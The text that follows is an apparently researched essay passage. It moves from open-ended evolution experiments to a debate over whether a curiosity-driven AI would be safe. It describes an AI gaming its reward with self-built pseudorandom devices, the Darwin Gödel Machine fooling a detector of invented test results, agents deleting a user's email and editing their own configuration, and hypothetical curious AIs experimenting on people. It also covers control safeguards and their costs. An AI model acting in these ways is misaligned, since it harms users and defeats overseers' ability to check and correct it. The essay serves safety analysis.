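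"Evolvability Is Inevitable" describes these increases in evolvability as happening without pressure to adapt, because no organism is better suited to its square than any other. But there is still selection pressure in the broader sense, since lineages that change more frequently leave more copies. The effect also needs empty niches. According to the paper, evolvability would probably not rise if every square were full from the start. "Inevitable" is also too strong a word for evolution in nature, where many mutations are harmful, whereas moving never injures an organism in the grid world.

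Pressure to adapt can raise evolvability too. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues made populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternate between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and acted as a reversible switch, so the bacteria could adapt again and again.

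Which kind of evolvability helps an organism depends on the changes it faces. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found two routes to evolvability in self-replicating computer programs. Higher mutation rates helped programs adapt to entirely new environments, while changes in what mutations tended to produce helped them readapt to environments they had met before. Neither constant change nor empty space guarantees that evolvability will rise. In the simulations in *The variability of evolvability*, whether it rose in changing environments depended on how traits affected fitness as well as on the pattern of selection.

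### A pass mark instead of a score

Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, argue that all successful organisms pass the same test by surviving and reproducing, and that evolution keeps finding new ways to pass it. They call such a test a minimal criterion, meaning a pass-or-fail condition for reproducing, with no extra reward for exceeding it.

Minimal-criterion novelty search adds to novelty search a minimal criterion that every candidate must meet to be selected. Plain novelty search had done badly when robots could wander out of the maze. The new method could, for example, reject every robot that leaves the maze and select the most novel of the rest. In two maze experiments, it solved the task more consistently than either plain novelty search or selection by closeness to the goal. Its drawback is that somebody has to find a first candidate that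 passes before the method has anything to select.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, went on to drop the novelty score. They proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary system must meet:

1. Individuals must pass a minimal criterion that is not trivial.
2. New individuals must create new ways of passing it.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
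4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no fixed limit.

The test world was Chromaria. Each creature has an evolved body shape and colour pattern, 100 colour sensors and a neural network that steers it. It starts at the centre of a white area with a coloured border and gets one attempt to settle. It succeeds if the mix of colours under its sensors differs from that of its own body by no more than 12.5 per cent. Every creature that succeeds gets a turn to reproduce, and a closer match gives no extra advantage. Its body stays in place, so a black creature that settles creates a new place for other black creatures to settle.

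To test the second condition, Soros and Stanley made settled creatures invisible to later ones, so the later ones could match only the original border and background. In each of two worlds, they ran five normal and five altered simulations of 50,000 reproductions each. The creatures spread into new places and developed new colours only in the normal runs. In one world, the variance of the creatures' positions was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the altered runs. In the other, it was 1,579 in the normal runs and 625 in the altered runs.

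Chromaria therefore needs creatures that create opportunities for one another. This is not very surprising, because the alteration removed every new place where a creature could settle. The experiment did not test the other three conditions, and a result from one artificial world can't show that a condition is necessary in all artificial worlds.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, tested the first condition by varying how closely a creature's colours had to match. In one version they removed the criterion, so every creature had an offspring whatever it did. Each of the 50 runs lasted 350,000 reproductions. To measure variety, they divided all possible colour mixtures into 216 classes and counted how many classes the creatures reached.

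| Required match | Runs | Colour classes reached (of 216) | Successful attempts to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Increased |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Increased |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Increased |
| None | 10 | 216 | Fell to zero |

With the strictest criterion, the creatures hardly varied from the first creature's colours. The loosest criterion produced the widest range of behaviour. Without a criterion, any attempt to settle would have succeeded, but the creatures gradually lost the ability to settle, and many crashed into walls. They still reached every colour class, so counting colour classes gives this failed world the highest possible score. Here too, variety is a poor measure of progress.

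Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. Their experiment shows that a population needs some selection to keep its abilities, but not that a minimal criterion works better than a graded score, because the control removed selection altogether. Chromaria has no explicit competition, but creatures whose offspring settle more often still leave more descendants. If 80 per cent of one type's offspring settle and 40 per cent of another's, an even split between the types becomes 67 and 33 per cent in one generation. This selection probably explains why the success rate roughly doubled in the runs with a criterion. In the control, every creature reproduced, so nothing removed the mutations that damaged the ability to settle.

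In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Stanley introduced minimal criterion coevolution, in which a population of robots evolves alongside the population of mazes used to test them. A robot may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot solves it. The method needs no archive, behaviour description or measure of distance. A single run produced a variety of increasingly complicated mazes and robots that could solve them.

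An easy maze passes this test just as well as a hard one, so the test doesn't push the mazes to get harder. They start out simple and can spread towards greater complexity as long as some robot can still solve them, much as Gould thought that organisms did. But the designers still chose mazes as the problems, and nothing in such a system could turn a maze into a different kind of problem, the way trees created a new kind for the ancestors of giraffes.

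### What fitness supplies, and what it lacks

Natural selection automatically accounts for a trait's drawbacks. A large brain uses energy, and an animal that explores may meet a predator, so curiosity spreads only if its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. A curiosity reward leaves them out unless the designer adds penalties for them. In TerraLingua, for example, agents told to be creative neglected to eat.

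In natural selection, death removes poorly adapted organisms and makes room for others. A curious agent that dies in a video game starts again. Its designer can subtract points for dying but has to decide how many, whereas nature requires no such decision because a dead animal has no further offspring.

Natural selection also acts on the whole organism. A behaviour description contains only a few numbers, so a robot can score well for finishing somewhere new even if its motors have burned out. An animal with a new way of walking must still feed itself, resist disease and find a mate, and it can fail for reasons no designer would have listed.

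The weakness of natural selection is that it can't favour a variant for its future usefulness. A variant that will be useful in a thousand generations has to survive every generation until then, and if it is slightly worse than its rivals it will probably disappear. An archive can preserve such a variant for as long as the designer likes. Curiosity can also lead an animal to learn something before it needs it, and lets it try many behaviours without dying each time one fails.

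Nature also preserves variety, but it does so because selection compares only organisms that compete for the same things, so a better grasshopper doesn't displace grass. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) regard the production of diversity as a second process that drives adaptation, alongside selection for fitness. This process works through new niches, coevolution and minimal criteria. They argue that reinforcement learning usually includes only selection for fitness, because it treats learning as a search for the best policy.

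Hamidi and Deacon also argue that a curiosity reward doesn't give an agent goals of its own, because it replaces one human-designed objective with another. An organism must maintain itself or die, so it can succeed or fail by a standard nobody assigned to it. They don't think evolution fully explains this standard, since evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves. They look for the standard's origin in the chemistry of the first such systems.

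Their most technical objection is to the assumption that a single number can express any goal. Suppose a day of foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and a 4 per cent risk of death, while a day in its burrow brings no food and no risk. If the animal must keep its average daily risk to 2 per cent, its best plan is to forage on half the days. No fixed daily rewards for foraging and staying home would make this the only best plan. The animal should forage every day if foraging brings a higher reward than staying home, and never if it brings a lower one. If the rewards are equal, any mixture is equally good.

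The example shows that some goals don't fit the assumption, but survival may fit it. Animals don't have a set risk budget. An animal that dies loses all its later rewards, and an ordinary sum of future rewards already includes that loss.

Abrantes and colleagues used reinforcement learning to pursue survival and reproduction directly, rewarding simulated agents for the survival and copying of their genes, including copies carried by relatives. In two simple worlds, these agents became better at surviving and reproducing than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. The method works only in a simulation, where the program can track every gene and assign the reward. Animals receive no such signal, so they depend on substitutes such as hunger and curiosity, which can stop helping them survive and reproduce when their surroundings change.

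## Would a capable AI driven by curiosity be safe?

Unlike natural selection, a curiosity reward does not penalize harmful exploration unless a designer adds a penalty for it. This matters little in a maze or a video game, but it would matter a great deal for an agent that could run laboratories, write software and plan better than people can. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Elon Musk have argued that curiosity would lead such an agent to treat people well.

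Schmidhuber's view is that AI would by default find people fascinating and protect them, according to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He bases this on compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves by finding a shorter description of its experience. Science and art both produce such savings, so he argues that an agent that wants the savings should want people around to produce them. *Unforeseen maximum*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, reports that he proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The New Atlantis's live coverage of the talk records his example of a robot that is bored in a dark room because it has nothing left to compress.

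Musk made a similar case in July 2023, when he presented his company xAI. He wanted its AI to be "maximally curious", and Fortune (2023) quotes his reason: "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity." He said that all the planets, moons and asteroids together were probably less interesting than people. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to have certain values might flip to the opposite ones.

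Some of Schmidhuber's later statements fit poorly with the hopeful case. In 2017 he told the Guardian that intelligent machines would give people about as much attention as people give ants. In their 2026 paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a learning system to choose its own material without human filtering. They don't discuss safety, but they argue, against OMNI, that what teaches a person may not teach a machine. This weakens the hopeful case because Musk's belief that Earth is more interesting than Mars is a human judgement, which a machine might not share.

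Musk has kept curiosity in his plan and added to it. Particle.news' *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe* reports a later conversation with the businessman Nikhil Kamath, and Quotewise, a collection of quotations, attributes to Musk the line "Curiosity will foster humanity." In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the commentator thezvi, a critic of Musk's position, infers that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether people survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

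### What a curious agent might do with people

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a reply to Musk published within days of the announcement, Scott Alexander argues that an AI could be curious about humans and still harm them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the general principles, then study only simulations. It might also lose interest in seeing people flourish. Alexander recalls that scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

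An agent that seeks information gain can have a reason to interfere with the world. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses about how a town would cope with a month without electricity. Watching the town on ordinary days doesn't help the agent choose between them, so it gains 0 bits. Cutting off the power for a month would show which hypothesis is right, a gain of 1 bit. An agent that values only information would therefore prefer to cut off the power. Human scientists often face the same kind of choice, and they refrain from such experiments because they also care about things other than the answer.

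A defender of the hopeful case can reply that people, unlike fruit flies, keep inventing things. An agent that confined them would have less to learn from them, and simulating them in enough detail to replace them might take more resources than leaving them alone. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect some natural systems, including living ones, to yield one layer of regularities after another almost without end. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the agent would get bored, but it gives the agent a reason to keep people only in whatever conditions make them most informative, and those might include wars and famines. And if the agent judged people by how recently they had yielded a discovery, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theorem suggests, it would turn elsewhere after a long period without one.

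Yudkowsky has also written about boredom as a human value. *Value is Fragile* (2009) imagines a mind with nearly all of humanity's values except the dislike of repetition. It finds the best experience and replays it forever. *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, argues that an AI would not develop the human kind of boredom just by being rational. An agent that explores to find the best option has no reason to continue once it has found it. The essays partly support Schmidhuber and Musk, since they treat novelty as essential to a good future. But they count against making it the only goal, because people want novelty together with friendship, freedom and much else, and a future could go wrong if any one of these were missing.

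### Getting curiosity into the machine

Alexander doubts that anyone could build Musk's AI. If xAI rewarded an AI for every action that looked curious, and the AI went off to uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons, several different goals could explain this behaviour. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if it emptied the solar system. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children complicate the picture. Or it might want complexity as measured by some formula, and prefer random noise to people. xAI could not tell from training which goal the AI had, and would find out only once the AI was powerful enough to act on it.

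Yudkowsky and Soares offer xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It). In July 2025, after being instructed not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) reports that it attacked Jews in its posts and that xAI's staff had to delete most of the more offensive ones. The incident shows that a company can ask a model for candour and get behaviour it didn't want. It provides little evidence about curiosity, because the instruction concerned what Grok should say in public, not what it should try to learn.

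Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, and order it to stop if it began to dissect people. An AI whose basic goal is curiosity could not be stopped this way. He also thinks that if values can flip to their opposite, as Musk fears, curiosity could flip too, producing an AI that preferred dull moon rocks to cities. Musk could answer that an obedient AI puts its owner in charge of everyone else. Alexander accepts this concern, but replies that whoever chooses the AI's goal also makes a decision for everyone else, and can't take it back.

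### Compression progress made to order

Even an AI that wanted exactly what Schmidhuber's formula rewards might have little use for people. It could build a sealed device that picks a random 256-bit key, uses it to generate and print a million random-looking bits, and later reveals the key.

1. Before the agent learns the key, it can find no pattern in the stream, so storing the stream costs about 1,000,000 bits.
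2. Once the agent has the key, it can store the key and a program for the generator instead. If the program takes 2,000 bits, the total is 2,256.
3. The reward is the saving, 997,744 bits.

The agent earned 920 bits in total for mastering the lever puzzle in room C. It earns more than a thousand times as much from the device, but learns nothing about the world except a number the device generated. A second device of the same design earns it slightly more than the first, about 999,700 bits, because the agent already has the program and needs only the new key.

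Rewards for learning progress are open to the same trick. Without the key, the agent guesses each new bit correctly half the time. With the key, it makes no mistakes, so its error rate falls from 0.5 to 0. Ordinary noise would have earned it nothing, because its error rate would have stayed at 0.5. A reward that solves the noisy-TV problem can therefore still fail when the agent builds a source of bits that look random until the key is revealed.

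The trick depends on limited computing power. The stream always had a description of about 2,256 bits, and an agent without that limit could have found it by trying every key. But there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, too many for any real machine to try, and Schmidhuber's theory is about real observers, whose computing power is limited.

Yudkowsky says in a note in *If Anyone Builds It* that he raised the argument in the question period after Schmidhuber's 2009 talk, and Arbital also credits him with it. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits a researcher named Rayhawk with the broader point that some things are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition but not to people. A person would tire of such devices after the second or third, but the formula counts every new key as a discovery.

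Arbital puts the general problem in symbols. Let U be the goal that the programmer wrote down and V what the programmer actually wants. Among the plans that the programmer thought of, the one that scores best on U is π₁, which might be to do science. The AI searches a wider set and finds π₀, which might be to fill the planet with sealed devices, such that

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], while E[V | π₀] is far below E[V | π₁].

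Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with an experiment on beetles. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues selected for groups of beetles whose numbers grew slowly. Some beetles evolved to lay fewer eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that ate larvae. None evolved to eat less. The experiment illustrates how a process can meet a target in ways nobody would have chosen, though the beetles did not plan the outcome as a capable AI might.

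### Closing the loophole

The most obvious fix is to give the agent no reward for data it made itself. Schmidhuber can't easily accept this, because he defines curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" new regularities. The rule would exclude composing music and proving theorems. Even experimental data are partly self-made, since the lamp in room C lights up only because the agent pulls the levers. The agent could also get around the rule by persuading somebody else to build the devices.

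The theory already includes a narrower rule. If the agent chooses the key itself, the key is in its stored history, so the agent can compress the stream from the start. Keeping an accurate history therefore blocks the simplest version of the trick, but it doesn't block a device that draws its key from physical noise and keeps it hidden.

Penalizing computation does surprisingly little to reduce the agent's gain from a generator of random-looking numbers. In the Speed Prior that Herrmann and Schmidhuber examine, and in a related measure by Leonid Levin, the penalty rises with the logarithm of a program's running time. If the generator takes 10 million steps, that adds about 23 bits to a description that saves almost a million. A harsher penalty of one bit per thousand steps would subtract 10,000 bits and leave the agent with about 988,000. Under the same rule, a weather model that needs 10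 billion steps would lose 10 million bits. The penalty therefore falls mainly on science, because simulating nature takes much more computation than generating random-looking numbers.

Rewarding only discoveries that shed light on earlier experience doesn't help either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard an object as most interesting when it leads to shorter descriptions of what the agent had already stored. Revealing the key to a stored stream shortens the stream's description, so it would still be rewarded.

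Their division of a description into structure and random detail suggests a more promising repair, although they don't propose it as a reward. The generator's program is structure, but the key is random detail, so an agent rewarded only for new structure would get some reward for the first device and none for later copies. To keep getting reward, it would have to invent a new kind of generator each time, which is harder but not impossible. No general method can compute this division exactly, so a working system would need an approximation, and the agent might find ways to exploit the approximation too.

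Designers could instead reward the agent only for better predictions of things it can't influence, such as the positions of distant stars. This would stop the trick, but the agent would no longer be rewarded for learning about anything it can influence, including people. If the designers add a list of permitted subjects, they bring back an external target.

The argument about manufactured progress assumes that the AI pursues the formula exactly, while Alexander's argument about training assumes that nobody can give it an exact goal. Critics need only one of these arguments to hold. If the designers succeed in making the formula the agent's goal, it has a reason to build devices that manufacture progress, and if they fail, they don't know what its goal is.

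### Keeping an open-ended system under control

Researchers who study open-ended systems have worried more about control than about whether machines will like people. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman asked in 2020 whether anyone could direct the creativity of such a system productively and predictably. They saw the system's search as both useful and dangerous because it reaches results that its designers did not foresee. Designers can make the search safer by narrowing it, but this may cut off the stepping stones to the most valuable results. They pose research questions and don't claim to have a solution.

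Hughes and colleagues warn that people can't guide or check a system they no longer understand, so one safeguard is to keep its results learnable for human observers. But this slows the system down. If it produces a thousand results a day and specialists can understand ten, either the other 990 wait or nobody checks them.

The fullest treatment comes from Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning which argues that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They define the risk of a future result A, as an observer estimates it at time t, as

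R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm that A would do and M_t is what the observer has learned by then. A safety check fails over time if one result has an estimated risk below the accepted limit and a later one exceeds it. By this definition, an ordinary chatbot also fails if its tenth answer is harmless and its hundredth is dangerous. What distinguishes an open-ended system is that its later results are harder to predict from the earlier ones, so a test today is a poorer guide to next year. Being hard to predict is still not the same as being harmful, since a surprising theorem may hurt nobody.

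The table sets out some of the safeguards that Sheth and colleagues discuss, with the price that each is likely to have.

| Danger | Safeguard | Cost to novelty |
|---|---|---|
| The system tries something nobody has tested | Keep it within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe | It can't use stepping stones outside that region |
| Its results become too complicated to check | Limit how complex each result may be, or how far it may differ from the last | Large leaps take many steps or never happen |
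| It outgrows its earlier safety training | Keep updating the training and the overseers | Exploration has to wait for the updates |
| One bad result leads to many more | Screen everything automatically and send doubtful cases to people | Reviewers may reject things for being unfamiliar |

A distance limit slows the system down but doesn't bound where it ends up. Suppose behaviours lie along a line, those from 0 to 10 are known to be safe, and the system may go 1 unit beyond the known region. It tries 11, and if that proves safe, it may try 12. If everything between 13 and 15 is harmful, it will never reach 16, however useful 16 might be. But if nothing on the way looks harmful, a hundred small steps will take it to 110, where the original safety tests may mean very little.

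Sheth and colleagues claim more generally that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They don't prove this, and a better automatic monitor could make a system safer without slowing it down or making its results less original. The trade-off is more convincing for a system that already uses the best safeguards available.

The examples come mainly from OpenClaw, a software agent for everyday jobs. One such agent started deleting a user's email after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and its owner noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. The second case shows how an agent can drift when it can edit its own instructions. But the first agent had a task and no reward for novelty, so its case illustrates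 a danger of long-running agents in general.

Sheth and colleagues also acknowledge that open-ended search can improve safety. A search for many different ways to make a model misbehave can find faults before users do. They argue that the search itself still needs to be examined, and that their aim is careful deployment, not a general halt to development.

### Which dangers come from curiosity itself

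A capable agent with almost any goal may acquire resources, resist being switched off or exploit errors in its score. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed the detector meant to catch invented test results while working on an ordinary programming task. Nearly every capable agent also has a reason to learn, because knowledge helps it achieve its goals. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this interest in truth as a means from an interest in it for its own sake. An agent that learns only as a means can stop when it knows enough for the job.

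Curiosity as a final goal adds several dangers. The agent never finishes, because once it masters one thing, it moves on to the next. It seeks out actions whose results it can't predict, which are also the actions whose safety nobody has checked. Burda and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when their game-playing agents kept jumping over a deadly skull. A curious agent's interest in people also gives it a reason to experiment on them just to see the results, a reason that an agent designing bridges wouldn't have. A curious agent is also harder to oversee, because its overseers have no plans to check its behaviour against, as they would for a bridge.

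A designer can reduce most of these dangers by making curiosity a small part of a larger goal and setting firm limits on what the agent may do. The dispute with Schmidhuber and Musk is about whether curiosity alone is enough, and on that question the critics have the better arguments. Their arguments don't show that an AI with some curiosity is more dangerous than one without any.

### A test with simulated inhabitants

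Experiments so far provide little evidence for or against either side's claims. Cloos and colleagues gave their island agents a description of a curious character, and the agents did nothing alarming, but the island had no inhabitants for them to harm. Hou and colleagues tested learning progress against noise they had added themselves, and gave no agent the means to hide a secret and reveal it later.

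Researchers could build a simulated world whose inhabitants farm, trade and invent things. It would also contain natural phenomena to investigate and parts from which an agent could make sealed number generators. The inhabitants would need land and energy that the agents could also use. Researchers would put agents of increasing ability into copies of this world. Some agents would be rewarded only for compression progress or learning progress, some would have an ordinary task such as running a mine, and some would have a task with a small curiosity bonus. Without the agents with tasks as controls, researchers couldn't tell the effects of curiosity from those of ability.

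The researchers would record how the inhabitants fared, how often the agents interfered with them, and how much of the reward came from generators. If Schmidhuber and Musk are right, the curious agents would protect the inhabitants, and more reliably as the agents became more capable. If Alexander is right, the curious agents would interfere with the inhabitants more than the mining agents do, and would neglect them once they stopped being informative. If Yudkowsky is right, the most capable agents would hardly study the inhabitants at all and would use the land for generators.

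A bad result would be strong evidence against the hopeful case, since it would show the failure in a world simple enough to inspect. A good result would be weaker evidence, because the agents could choose only among the options in the simulation, and a more capable AI in the real world might find one that the researchers had not thought to include.
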